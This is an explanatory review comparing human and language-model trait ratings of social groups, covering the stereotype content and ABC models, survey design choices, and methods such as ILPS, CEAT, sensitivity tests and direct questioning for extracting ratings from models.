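# Language-model and human trait ratings of social groups, and how they differ by annotator race and gender

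## Trait ratings, stereotypes and why models are compared with people

A trait rating is a score for how strongly a trait, such as trustworthiness, is associated with a social group. Social psychologists have long collected trait ratings from people to measure stereotypes. Researchers now collect the same ratings from language models, the programs behind chat assistants, and check how closely they match people's ratings.

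*Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models* (Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2022) compared human and model trait associations for 25 groups in the United States, including Black people. Participants moved a slider from 0 ("untrustworthy") to 100 ("trustworthy") to show how they thought American society sees each group. White participants' answers for Black people averaged 29.9. The researchers also gave the language model RoBERTa sentences of the form "That [group] is ___" and computed how much more strongly it associated the group with "trustworthy" than with "untrustworthy". This score is not on a scale from 0 to 100, so it can't be compared directly with 29.9. The researchers instead compared rankings, checking whether the traits that people associate most strongly with a group are also the strongest in the model.

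*How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2024) adopts a dictionary definition of a stereotype as a set of generalised beliefs and expectations about what the members of a group are like. Under this definition, a stereotype need not be hostile or false. The glossary of *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* (2025) defines the perceiver as the person or section of society that holds the belief. Every trait rating therefore involves two groups. The target group is the group that people rate. An annotator is a person who gives ratings, and an annotator group is a set of annotators who share an attribute, such as race or gender. In the example above, Black people are the target group and the white participants are an annotator group.

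### The stereotype content model

Following the psychologist Gordon Allport's work of the 1950s, social psychologists had mostly treated prejudice as a uniform dislike of a group. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) argued that this view misses many familiar stereotypes, which mix favorable and unfavorable traits. Elderly people, for example, are commonly stereotyped as kind but incapable, and rich people as capable but cold.

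The stereotype content model of Fiske and colleagues places groups on two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth is how friendly, sincere and well-meaning a group's members seem, and competence is how able they seem to act on their intentions. Fiske and colleagues chose these dimensions on the grounds that someone who meets a stranger wants to know whether the stranger means harm, and then whether the stranger could do any. They predicted that high-status groups would seem competent and that groups that seem to compete with others for resources would seem cold.

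Crossing warmth with competence gives four combinations, and Fiske and colleagues linked an emotion to each. In *The BIAS Map*, Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2007) added behaviour, using two correlational studies with 616 people and two experiments with 350. They found that warmth stereotypes shape active behaviour, so people are inclined to help groups they see as warm and harass groups they see as cold. Competence stereotypes shape passive behaviour, so people tend to associate with groups they see as competent and neglect those they don't.

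| Warmth | Competence | Example groups | Emotion | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | one's own group, close allies | pride, admiration | helping, associating |
| High | Low | elderly people, disabled people, housewives | pity, sympathy | helping, neglecting |
| Low | High | Asians, Jews, rich people, feminists | envy, jealousy | associating, harassing |
| Low | Low | welfare recipients, poor people | contempt, disgust, anger, resentment | harassing, neglecting |

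The survey evidence for this scheme is good, though messier than the table. In one study by Fiske and colleagues, 148 undergraduates rated 25 groups on five-point scales. The researchers dropped drug dealers, whose warmth score was far below the others, and sorted the remaining 24 groups into clusters. One cluster, which included Asians, Jews, men and rich people, averaged 4.29 for competence and 3.23 for warmth. Disabled and elderly people were in a cluster with the opposite profile, averaging 2.28 for competence and 3.73 for warmth. Only poor people, welfare recipients and homeless people scored low on both. Seven groups, including Black people, Hispanics, Muslims and gay men, scored in the middle and fitted none of the four combinations. As predicted, perceived status correlated with perceived competence across groups (0.98), and perceived competition correlated negatively with warmth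 (-0.64).

An earlier study in the same paper suggests why Black people were rated in the middle. When the researchers split the category by class, participants rated Black professionals as competent and poor Black people as low on both dimensions, alongside poor white people. An average for a broad group can hide two quite different stereotypes.

The cluster that scored high on both dimensions consisted of Christians, middle-class people, students, white people and women. Fiske and colleagues remark that this describes most of their own sample: all 148 participants were students, 122 were white and 111 were women. The survey had asked for society's view, not the participants' own. Fiske and colleagues explain the result by saying that these are society's reference groups, and that even people outside them describe shared stereotypes from the dominant groups' point of view. They may well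 be right, but with four Black participants, the study can't distinguish this explanation from the simpler possibility that people rate their own groups kindly.

### The ABC model

Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016), in *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, raised a different objection, that participants in the earlier surveys had used warmth and competence because the researchers had given them scales for both. Koch (2016), in *Good is generally more alike than bad in the information ecology*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same research, illustrates this with cars. If people rate cars only on the number of airbags and the top speed, the researcher will get a neat two-dimensional map of cars, but the map isn't evidence that people think about cars in those terms.

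Koch and colleagues tried to derive the dimensions from the data. They first asked 213 people to name 40 social groups each, without examples or criteria, and kept the groups that more than a tenth of them named. New participants then judged how dissimilar the groups were, pair by pair, on whatever basis came to mind. Multidimensional scaling, a statistical method, turned these judgements into a map on which similar groups lie close together. Finally, the researchers collected trait ratings of the same groups, on 24 candidate scales in the first study, and looked for the traits that best matched directions on the map. The project included seven studies and 4,451 participants.

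The two directions that stood out were agency (socio-economic success) and beliefs (from conservative to progressive). Communion, which is close to what Fiske and colleagues call warmth, depended on the other two rather than forming a separate direction. Participants saw groups that were average in both agency and beliefs as warm and trustworthy, and groups at the extremes, such as managers, homeless people and punks, as less so. Agency, beliefs and communion give the ABC model its name, and researchers measure them with 16 pairs of opposite traits.

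| Dimension | Trait pairs |
|---|---|
| Agency | powerless–powerful; low status–high status; dominated–dominating; poor–wealthy; unconfident–confident; unassertive–competitive |
| Beliefs | traditional–modern; religious–science-oriented; conventional–alternative; conservative–liberal |
| Communion | untrustworthy–trustworthy; dishonest–sincere; cold–warm; threatening–benevolent; repellent–likable; egoistic–altruistic |

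Power is part of agency, and trustworthiness is part of communion. The stereotype content model similarly places trustworthiness under warmth, and "trustworthy" was one of six warmth items in the study of 148 undergraduates. The two models differ more on power. Fiske and colleagues treated power and status as predictors of perceived competence, which they measured with words such as "capable" and "skillful", whereas Koch and colleagues included power, status and wealth in the agency dimension itself. A high agency score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people think a group is competent, even though status and competence were almost perfectly correlated in the older surveys.

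Psychologists have since moved towards a compromise. *Dimensions of Stereotypes About Groups*, a review article, splits warmth into morality and friendliness, splits competence into ability and assertiveness, and keeps status and beliefs as two further dimensions. Trustworthiness falls under morality in this scheme, so a group can in principle seem friendly without seeming honest.

Cao and colleagues chose the ABC model for their work on language models because Koch and colleagues had selected its traits to distinguish a large number of American groups, and because researchers can apply the same 16 trait pairs to groups that nobody has studied before. The traits are abstract, however, so a scale from repellent to likable will not pick up a specific stereotype such as that of the "angry Black woman".

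### Two kinds of language model

A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely in a given context, using patterns learned from large amounts of text. Studies in this field use two kinds of model, and the meaning of a trait rating depends on which kind produced it.

BERT and RoBERTa, the two models that Cao and colleagues tested, are masked language models, which are trained to predict hidden words in ordinary sentences. Given "All immigrants are ___", such a model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and a researcher can look up the probabilities of "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". The model was not built to answer questions, so the researcher has to construct a rating from these probabilities.

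Researchers can put survey questions directly to an instruction-tuned model, which has had further training in following requests, as chat assistants have. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked versions of GPT, Gemini and LLaMA for scores from 1 to 5 and put nearly the same question to 97 people. This method is more convenient, and the answers look just like human ones. But they are less direct evidence of what the model absorbed from text, because the further training affects which answers it will give. In pilot tests, the models often refused to rate groups on negative attributes, so Ostrow and Lopez used only positive ones. Masked models don't refuse in this way, but they are now old, and results from RoBERTa may not apply to a current assistant.

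### Three reasons for the comparison

Researchers compare model ratings with human ratings to audit a model for stereotypes, to check that a measure of model bias works, or to find out whether a model could replace human annotators. High agreement is a good result for the last two purposes but a bad one for an audit, where it means the model has reproduced the stereotypes. Researchers often report the same kind of correlation for all three purposes, so readers need to know a study's purpose to interpret it.

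Ostrow and Lopez audited language models by asking about seven groups defined by gender or sexuality and comparing how people and models ranked them on warmth and competence. People, GPT and LLaMA all ranked women highest on warmth and men highest on competence. In Gemini's ratings, by contrast, warmth fell almost as fast as competence rose. When they had the models write freely, they found more negative portrayals of bisexual and nonbinary people, often centred on hardship. The writing test matters for an audit because few users ask an assistant to score a social group from 1 to 5, while many ask it for a story.

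Some audits compare model ratings with a general pattern in human ratings instead of with a set of human scores. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) collected warmth and competence ratings of 34 regional identities from six recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In all six, regions rated higher on warmth tended to be rated lower on competence. The correlations ranged from -0.16 to -0.56 and were statistically significant in five models. This resembles the mixed stereotypes that Fiske and colleagues described, but it is weaker evidence than a group-by-group match, because a model could show the same trade-off while rating different regions as warm or cold than people do.

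Researchers also use human ratings to check the methods that measure stereotypes in models. Several methods can extract associations between groups and traits from a masked model, and their results differ. Cao and colleagues calculated how well each method's scores agreed with the survey, then applied the best-performing combination of method and model to combined identities, most of which had no survey ratings. *SODAPOP* (2022) introduces a method for discovering social biases in models that answer questions about everyday situations, and uses the same survey to check it. Three of its authors independently matched words that the method had linked to particular groups with traits from the ABC model, so that "brutal", for instance, counted towards "threatening". They then compared the resulting order of groups with the order from the human ratings.

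This kind of check assumes, as *SODAPOP* states openly, that models reflect human biases. If they do, a good measure should find stereotypes that people would recognise. Poor agreement may mean that the measure is bad or that the model lacks the stereotype. In the study by Cao and colleagues, agreement between RoBERTa and the same human ratings ranged from almost nothing to modest, depending on the measure. Such results help rank the measures, but they don't show how much of the remaining disagreement is due to the model.

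Replacing annotators is the most ambitious of the three aims. Psychological surveys take time and money, and Fraser and colleagues describe growing interest in using text and language models to supplement or even replace them. To test the idea on ten occupations, they took ratings of social groups from an earlier survey of 400 online workers and tried to recover them from several kinds of text, including sentences by ChatGPT and posts on Twitter. Every source gave good estimates of status and of morality, which the survey had measured with "trustworthy" and "honest". Estimates of assertiveness and beliefs were less accurate.

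Some of that gap is unrelated to the models. Fraser and colleagues also analysed adjectives that the survey participants wrote just before giving their ratings. Farmers ranked last of the ten occupations for assertiveness on the rating scales but second in the analysis of the adjectives. If people's own words, scored with the researchers' method, don't match their ratings, a mismatch between ratings and ChatGPT's text is weak evidence that the model holds a different stereotype.

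Replacing a survey with a model also requires more accuracy than the other two uses. For an audit, or for choosing between measures, it may be enough that the model ranks groups in roughly the same order as people do, but a researcher replacing a survey will usually need the scores themselves to be right. In the study by Ostrow and Lopez, average human ratings of the seven groups ranged from 2 to 4, while the models' averages all fell between 3 and 4. GPT and LLaMA kept much of the human ordering, but using either model's ratings instead would have made society look kinder than the human participants thought it was.

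## How people are asked to rate social groups

Any comparison between a language model and people depends on how researchers questioned the people. The survey by Cao and colleagues deserves a detailed look because *SODAPOP* reused its ratings and its design involves choices that psychologists still argue about.

### The survey by Cao and colleagues

Cao and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each participant rated five groups on the 16 trait pairs of the ABC model, a total of 80 ratings. Participants earned $2 and took about ten minutes on average, or seven to eight seconds per rating.

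Each question began "As viewed by American society, (while my own opinions may differ)" and then asked, for example, how powerless versus powerful the group is. Participants answered with the 0-to-100 slider. The instructions repeated that the researchers wanted to know how people in America view the groups, not what participants personally believed.

Each group had its own page, and participants couldn't go back to an earlier one. People who rate several groups in a row are known to adjust one answer to be fair or consistent with another. This design limits the problem but doesn't remove it, since participants still remember the groups they have just rated. *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map* (Findor, Lášticová and colleagues, 2020) avoided it by having each participant rate a single group.

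The 25 target groups included men, women, Black people, Muslims, veterans and blind people. For each group, Cao and colleagues collected 20 sets of ratings that passed their quality checks. Participants came from 26 states, and their racial make-up roughly matched the US census (55.4% white, 25.6% Hispanic and 15.1% Black). The 20 people rating a typical group would therefore include about three Black participants. More than 96% of participants were aged 40 or under, so the scores for elderly people show how younger adults think Americans view that group.

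### The quality checks

Researchers who pay people to label data often catch careless workers with test questions that have known answers, or by comparing workers with each other. Neither method suits this survey. There is no correct answer to how American society sees Buddhists, and two careful people can disagree about it. Cao and colleagues instead tested whether participants were paying attention and whether they agreed with themselves:

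1. After the first group, participants had to name the group they had just rated.
2. After the second group, they had to name one trait they had marked high and one they had marked low.
3. The fifth group was a repeat of one of the first four. The researchers discarded participants whose two sets of answers agreed less than 80% of the time.

Because of the repeat, each person rated only four different groups. Of the 247 participants, 114 (46%) failed. Far fewer people failed the two attention questions used by Findor and colleagues, 103 out of 1,393. The difference probably has more to do with how hard the checks were than with how careful the participants were.

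Cao and colleagues take the high failure rate as a sign that the checks were needed, and many of the 114 people were no doubt answering carelessly. But the checks could also exclude some careful participants. Someone who thinks society has no clear view of a group will leave most sliders near the middle and have no high or low trait to name. Someone who is unsure what society thinks may give a different answer the second time. Excluding these people would leave a sample with firmer ideas about each stereotype, so the average ratings would make the stereotypes look sharper than they are. Cao and colleagues don't report how the people who failed differed from those who passed, so it is unclear whether the checks also changed the balance of race or gender.

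The figures from Findor and colleagues suggest that failing a check can depend on the question as well as the person. They randomly assigned people to four versions of a questionnaire. The version in which participants were asked how most people in Slovakia see the country's Hungarian minority accounted for 40 of the 103 failures, while each of the others accounted for between 18 and 23.

### Personal belief or perceived social view

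Cao and colleagues asked for society's opinion, following Fiske and colleagues, who gave almost the same instruction in 2002. One purpose of the instruction is to reduce social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that seem acceptable instead of true ones. A person who would not admit to finding a group untrustworthy may be willing to report that other people do. The instruction also suits the theory, since Fiske and colleagues wanted to measure the stereotypes that a culture shares.

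Annotators can find it hard or unpleasant to report a perceived social view, which is what they think society believes about a group. A few participants told Cao and colleagues that they felt unqualified to speak for others. Findor and colleagues describe earlier interviews with 24 people in Slovakia, who found it easier and more pleasant to give their own opinion than the majority's.

People can also be wrong about what others think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. When they misjudge how prejudiced others are, they usually overestimate it. A survey that asks how society views a group could therefore find a strong stereotype that hardly any participants hold.

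In *Internal Motivation to Control Prejudice Mediates Stereotype Knowledge-to-Endorsement Link*, Kurdi randomly assigned 399 American online workers to one of two versions of a survey to see how much the instruction matters. One asked how society views five groups, and the other asked for the participants' own views. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Target group | Warmth: society's view | Warmth: own view | Competence: society's view | Competence: own view |
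|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle class | 3.98 | 3.72 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
| Professionals | 3.26 | 3.26 | 4.24 | 3.99 |
| Elderly people | 4.02 | 3.84 | 2.59 | 3.24 |
| African Americans | 2.81 | 3.47 | 2.83 | 3.43 |
| Homeless people | 2.27 | 3.03 | 1.68 | 2.65 |

Ratings of the groups are much closer together when people give their own views. The gap in competence between professionals and homeless people, for example, falls from 2.56 points to 1.34. The order of the groups stays the same for competence, and for warmth the only change is that African Americans move above professionals. For these five groups, a researcher who only needs a ranking could use either instruction, but the scores themselves would be quite different.

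*‘Society thinks they are cold and/or incompetent, but I do not’* (Kotzur, Veit and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments with 301, 126 and 1,221 participants. In these experiments, people rated a group more negatively when speaking for society than for themselves, but only on a dimension where the group already had a poor reputation. The ratings of elderly people in the table fit this pattern. Participants speaking for society rated them as much less competent, the negative part of the stereotype, but not as less warm.

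Findor and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 1,269 ethnic Slovaks, who rated either the Roma, a heavily stigmatised minority, or Hungarians, a better-off one. Again, people gave less favourable ratings when they were asked to answer for society. The instruction affected answers about emotions and behaviour, such as whether people would help or exclude the group, far more than answers about warmth and competence.

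These gaps could show how much prejudice people hide when they speak for themselves, or how much they overestimate the prejudice of others. An experiment that changes only the instruction can't separate the two explanations.

Asking for society's view may not keep participants' own attitudes out of their answers. Fiske and colleagues argued that it mostly does, because a participant's ethnicity and gender rarely predicted the ratings. In a second experiment, with 308 people, Kurdi measured how much participants personally cared about being unprejudiced. Those who cared more gave African Americans higher ratings, and this difference was not detectably smaller when the question was about society. The table shows that people do follow the instruction, but their own attitudes still seem to affect what they report.

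Kotzur and colleagues propose instead to measure a shared stereotype by asking people for their own views and averaging the answers. Findor and colleagues object that an average of private opinions can't show what people take the social norm to be, or whether they agree about it, and that researchers should treat personal and shared stereotypes as potentially separate. This seems right, because what people believe others think can influence how they act, even if the belief is mistaken. It is harder to say which measure is better for comparison with a language model. Models learn from text that contains both people's own opinions and their descriptions of what others think, so there is no obvious reason to expect a model to match one rather than the other.

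### Whether the scales work for every group

Researchers usually measure warmth by asking about several traits, such as "friendly" and "sincere", and averaging the answers. Halkias and Diamantopoulos (2020), in *Universal Dimensions of Individuals' Perception*, criticise how psychologists chose the original traits and how later researchers replaced them with untested ones. In the marketing studies they reviewed, the words used for warmth include "trustworthy", "caring", "extrovert" and "flirty". Two studies that report results about warmth may therefore have measured different things. Halkias and Diamantopoulos ran seven studies to find a set of traits that works consistently.

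*Examining the Structural Validity of Stereotype Content Scales* (Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues, 2022), the largest test of these scales, re-analysed 107 datasets with 31,673 English-speaking and German participants. It treated each target in each dataset as a separate case, for a total of 1,093. On average the scales were reliable, meaning that people who rated a target higher on one warmth trait tended to rate it higher on the others, and likewise for the competence traits. But only about 35% of cases fit the theory's claim that the traits form two distinct dimensions.

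Friehs and colleagues then checked whether researchers could fairly compare average scores between targets. Suppose people see two groups as equally warm, but feel it would be offensive to call one untrustworthy. That group will get a higher score on trustworthiness, and so a higher warmth average, and a researcher will find a difference in warmth that doesn't exist. To rule this out, statisticians test whether groups with the same underlying warmth also get the same scores on the individual traits, a property called scalar invariance. Only about 11% of the 1,093 cases had scalar invariance, even when the researchers allowed some exceptions.

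The 11% figure makes the scales look a little worse than they are, because it counts every case that failed the earlier test as a failure here too. Of the 349 cases that were candidates for this comparison, 125 (36%) passed. When a scale fails the test, a published difference between two groups may still be real, but it could also be due to the way people used the scale. Even so, a pass rate of about one in three is poor, given that comparing average scores is the most common method in this field.

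The experiments on instructions have the same weakness. Kotzur and colleagues had to drop many comparisons because the scales didn't meet the statistical requirements for them. In their first experiment, the two-dimensional structure held for only one of six groups. Findor and colleagues found that their scales were not fully comparable across the four versions of the questionnaire. Some of the gap between personal and social views may therefore come from people using the scales differently.

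Friehs and colleagues tested only warmth and competence scales, and note that the scales of rival models may be no better. Cao and colleagues avoid part of the problem by analysing the 16 ABC traits one at a time instead of combining them into dimensions. But their survey, with 20 ratings per group, is too small to test properly whether people use the sliders the same way for every group. Ranking a group's traits also requires assuming that a score of 60 between "poor" and "wealthy" is comparable with a score of 60 between "cold" and "warm".

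### What averaging hides

Cao and colleagues averaged the ratings for each group and trait before comparing them with a model, and they acknowledge that this loses information. The table shows four invented sets of ratings from 20 annotators. The standard deviation measures how spread out the ratings are around their average.

| Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 at 50 | 50 | 0 |
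| Ten at 0, ten at 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All 20 at 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Sixteen at 50, four at 0 | 40 | 20 |

In the first row, all annotators agree that society sees the group as average on the trait. In the second, they disagree completely, but the average is the same. The last two rows show a weak stereotype that everyone reports and a strong one that only a fifth of annotators report, again with equal averages. A comparison based only on averages would miss these differences, but reporting the standard deviation would show them.

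Disagreement of this kind may explain why several of the scales in the Slovak experiment worked worst when participants described how society sees the Roma. Findor and colleagues suggest that people were responding to contradictory norms, since Slovak politicians often speak of the Roma in dehumanising terms while the law forbids discrimination against them. Averaging such answers would produce a moderate rating that few people had given.

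A single rating in the middle of the slider is ambiguous too. It could mean that society sees a group as neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, that opinion is divided, or that the participant doesn't know.

Averages of 20 ratings are also imprecise. In Kurdi's first experiment, ratings of how warm society considers African Americans had a standard deviation of 0.84 on the five-point scale, or about 21 points on a slider from 0 to 100. If the ratings in Cao and colleagues' survey varied by that much, an average of 20 would have a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 9 points. Small differences between traits could easily be due to chance, so a model might rank the traits differently from the survey without being wrong about the stereotype.

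The average also depends on who takes part. Over half of the participants were white, so when white and Black annotators rate a group differently, as they do for some groups in this survey, the overall average is usually closer to the white annotators' ratings.

### Defaulting

Even annotators who give the same rating may have different people in mind. Cao and colleagues warn of defaulting, in which people who hear the name of a broad group think of the members their culture treats as standard. A participant asked about men may picture white, straight men who are not transgender, because people tend to mention race or sexuality only when it departs from that default. The resulting score would be a poor measure of how society sees Black men or gay men.

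The survey can't show how often this happened, because participants rated men, white people and Black people as separate groups and never rated white men or Black men. White participants gave men and white people almost the same average score for power (81.4 and 80.7), but gave Black people 37.1. Defaulting could explain these scores, but participants may instead have thought of men of all races and believed that society sees men as powerful.

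Asking about narrower groups would help settle the matter. Bye, Solianik and colleagues (2022) took this approach in Norway in *Stereotypes of Women and Men Across Gender Subgroups*. They ran a pilot study with 60 people to find the most salient subgroups of women and men, then had 191 people rate those subgroups on warmth and competence. The drawback is that the number of groups grows quickly. Combining two genders with the five racial and ethnic categories that Cao and colleagues used would give ten groups, each needing its own 20 annotators.

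Language models can also default to white when a label doesn't specify race, since writers often leave out a man's race when they assume he is white. If both the annotators and the model treat "men" as white men, their ratings may agree closely without measuring a stereotype of men in general.

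## How a trait rating is obtained from a language model

A person can rate a group on a trait by moving a slider to a number such as 30, but a language model produces words and probabilities of words, so researchers have to decide which of these to count as a rating. They have done this in several ways.

For the masked models BERT and RoBERTa, Cao and colleagues compared three scores, two from earlier work and one of their own. Each measures how strongly the model associates a group with an adjective. A group's rating on a trait pair such as powerless–powerful is the score for "powerful" minus the score for "powerless", so a positive rating means that the model associates the group more strongly with "powerful".

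### The increased log probability score

The input is a sentence with a blank, such as "Mechanics are ___." The model assigns a probability to an adjective such as "warm" in the blank, but some adjectives are more common than others whatever the group. The increased log probability score (ILPS) corrects for this by dividing the adjective's probability by its probability when the group is hidden too. In the formula, *g* is the group, *t* is the adjective and each square is a hidden word.

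$$\text{ILPS}(g,t)=\log\frac{P(\square=t\mid g\text{ are }\square)}{P(\square_2=t\mid \square_1\text{ are }\square_2)}$$

The table works through an example with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Adjective | Probability after "Mechanics are" | Probability with the group hidden | Ratio | ILPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.0015 | 0.0010 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| cold | 0.0020 | 0.0040 | 0.5 | -0.69 |

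The score for the cold–warm pair is 0.41 − (−0.69) = 1.10, which leans towards "warm" because mentioning mechanics makes "warm" more likely than usual and "cold" less likely. "Cold" is still the more likely word after "Mechanics are".

For a given trait pair, the correction shifts every group's score by the same amount, so it can't change which group is rated warmest. It does change the order of traits within a group, which is the order Cao and colleagues compared with people's ratings.

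A language model stores some words in pieces, and the probability of such a word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Suppose a model splits an adjective in two and gives the first piece a probability of 0.01 and the second a probability of 0.2 once the first is in place. The whole word then has a probability of 0.002. The original code for ILPS used only one piece, so it might have taken 0.01, which also covers every other word that starts with that piece. Cao and colleagues added a version that multiplies the probabilities of all the pieces.

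The score also depends on the sentence. Cao and colleagues wrote many variants, including "Why are [group] ___?" and "People believe that [group] are ___." They tried these on four groups, using five human ratings of each, and kept the one or two sentences that best reproduced the human ratings. RoBERTa tended to do best with "That [group] is ___", and BERT with "All [group] are ___" or "[Group] should be ___." Choosing sentences this way probably overstates the models' agreement with people a little, because the four groups are also among the 25 in the main comparison. Cao and colleagues also report results without those four groups. The wording also affects what the score means, since someone could agree that "men should be confident" while thinking that most men are not.

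### The contextualized embedding association test

The contextualized embedding association test (CEAT) compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words in context. Words with similar uses tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures this similarity on a scale from -1 to 1. Because a word's embedding changes with the sentence around it, the test samples 1,000 Reddit sentences containing each word.

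The original test compares two sets of group words, such as words for men and words for women. Most of the groups that Cao and colleagues studied have no natural opposite, so they adapted the test to score one group at a time:

$$\text{CEAT}(g,A,B)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{t\in A}\cos(g,t)-\operatorname{mean}_{t\in B}\cos(g,t)}{\operatorname{sd}_{t\in A\cup B}\cos(g,t)}$$

*A* and *B* contain the adjectives from the two ends of a trait, and sd is the standard deviation of all the cosines. If a group's average cosine is 0.42 with "warm" and 0.36 with "cold", and the standard deviation is 0.10, the score is (0.42 − 0.36) / 0.10 = 0.6.

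CEAT avoids the problem of choosing a template by using sentences from Reddit, but those sentences need not be about people. Many of those containing "cold" are probably about the weather, and "Black" and "blind" are similarly ambiguous. Opposites such as "rich" and "poor" also tend to appear in similar sentences, which can make the difference between the two ends of a trait small and unreliable. Cao and colleagues saw no clear way to build a comparable embedding for a word that the model splits into pieces, so they did not address that problem.

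### The sensitivity test

Cao and colleagues designed the sensitivity test (SeT) to measure how much a model would have to change for a given adjective to become its top prediction. They did so because two adjectives can have the same probability even when one prediction would be easier to change. For example, a model might give the same low probability to "competent" after "Blind people are" and to "kind" after "Men are". Its training data probably contains far fewer sentences about blind people than about men, so a handful of new examples might change the first prediction, while changing the second would take many more.

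The calculation changes only the model's last layer. By that point the model has turned the sentence into a list of numbers, *h*. The last layer is a table of numbers, *A*, that converts *h* into a raw score for every word in the vocabulary, and the word with the highest raw score is the top prediction. SeT finds the smallest change to the table that puts adjective *t* ahead of every other word *t′* by a margin γ, which Cao and colleagues set to 1:

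$$\Delta(A,h,t)=\min_{A'}\lVert A'-A\rVert_2^2\quad\text{such that}\quad (A'h)_t\ge (A'h)_{t'}+\gamma\ \text{ for all } t'\neq t$$

As in ILPS, the researchers compare the result with the same calculation when the group is hidden:

$$\text{SeT}(g,t)=\log\frac{\Delta(A,h_g,t)}{\Delta(A,h_\square,t)}$$

A large change means a weak association, so they reverse the sign to make higher scores mean stronger associations.

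Suppose that after "Mechanics are" only one word is ahead of "warm", by 3 points. With the 1-point margin, "warm" has to gain 4 points on it. The smallest change is to raise "warm" by 2 and lower the other word by 2, which gives a sum of squares of 2² + 2² = 8, whereas raising "warm" alone would give 4² = 16. If the lead is 5 points when the group is hidden, "warm" has to gain 6, and the sum is 3² + 3² = 18. The full calculation also divides each sum by the squared length of *h*, which cancels out if the length is the same in both cases. The score is the negative logarithm of 8/18, or 0.81, which is positive because mentioning mechanics brings "warm" closer to the top.

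The smallest change depends only on the raw scores and the length of *h*. The calculation doesn't use the training data, so SeT is at best an indirect sign of how much the model has read about a group. SeT also requires access to the model's last layer, so it can't be used on models that companies offer only as a service.

### Direct questions

Researchers can reuse a psychologist's questionnaire with an instruction-tuned model. In *STEREOMAP*, Jeoung, Ge and Diesner (2023) adapted Fiske and colleagues' questions for Bard, GPT-3.5 and the older text-davinci-003. They asked each model how American society views each group on traits such as "trustworthy" and "skillful", from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), and told it that its personal beliefs were not of interest. They ran each model ten times and averaged the answers into warmth and competence scores.

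This method most closely matches what human participants do, but the answers can be coarse. In *SCoUT*, Wu, Li and Xue (2026) scored 98 groups with the method of Jeoung and colleagues and found that more than a third received exactly the same warmth score. They attribute this to anchoring, in which a model keeps returning to the same few points on the scale.

Some models can also give higher ratings overall than others, for reasons unrelated to any particular group. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) asked several models to rate profiles of imaginary people. Some models gave consistently higher ratings than others, but each model's ratings were stable when the researchers repeated the test, and the models largely agreed on how the profiles ranked. The profiles were designed to be attractive, mixed or unattractive, so the models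 probably agreed on their ranking more easily than they would on a ranking of social groups.

### Probabilities of the answers

Researchers can get a finer score by reading the probability the model assigns to each possible answer instead of the single answer it gives. The table gives invented probabilities for the answers to a question about how warm two groups seem.

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted average |
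|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 3.10 |
| Group B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 3.40 |

A researcher who took only the most likely answer would record a 3 for both groups and miss the difference. The weighted average is only meaningful if the model is likely to begin its reply with a number. If it is likely to refuse or to start with a remark about stereotypes, the five probabilities may add up to very little, and rescaling them to sum to 1 would give a score based on answers the model would almost never write. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the methods that turn probabilities into text can also produce output that differs from the most probable words. The text a model writes is better for predicting how it will behave, though the probabilities may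 be better for studying what it has learned.

Researchers can also use probabilities to test a model without naming a group. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compares the probabilities of adjectives after matched prompts in African American English and standard American English. An adjective gets a positive score if it is more likely after the African American English version. The study averages the scores over prompts and model versions and ranks the adjectives. This method avoids the caution that a racial label can trigger, but it measures associations with a dialect that not all Black Americans speak.

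### Free descriptions

A rating scale covers only the traits the researcher chose to include. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, instead asked ChatGPT 3.5, Mixtral and Llama 3 to list 50 characteristics that most Americans would use to describe a group. They used 1,366 terms for 87 social categories. For example, "wealthy" and "millionaire" both referred to rich people.

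They then looked up each characteristic in dictionaries that sort more than 15,700 words into dimensions such as morality, ability, status and health. This gives three scores for each dimension. Prevalence is the share of a group's characteristics that concern the dimension. Direction ranges from −1, when all of those characteristics fall at the low end of the dimension, to +1, when all fall at the high end. Valence measures how negative or positive they are. If 10 of a group's 50 characteristics concern morality, eight of them like "honest" and two like "dishonest", the prevalence is 10/50 = 0.20 and the direction is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

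The main advantage of free descriptions over a rating scale is that they show prevalence, or how often a trait is mentioned. In Nicolas and Caliskan's example, Americans rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and competent, but when describing them freely, they mostly mention the warmth of nurses and the competence of doctors. Similarly, ChatGPT wrote more about sociability when describing women and more about assertiveness when describing men. Warmth and competence together accounted for only 54% to 63% of the characteristics the models generated, so a questionnaire limited to those two dimensions would miss more than a third of them.

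The dictionaries are cruder than a human reader because they score a word the same way whichever group it describes, and can count one word towards several dimensions. The length of the list also affects the ratings. Only 7.8% of the first characteristics that ChatGPT gave were about sociability, compared with 17.5% of the fiftieth, so asking for five words instead of 50 would make sociability seem less central to the groups. The shares for the other dimensions changed less.

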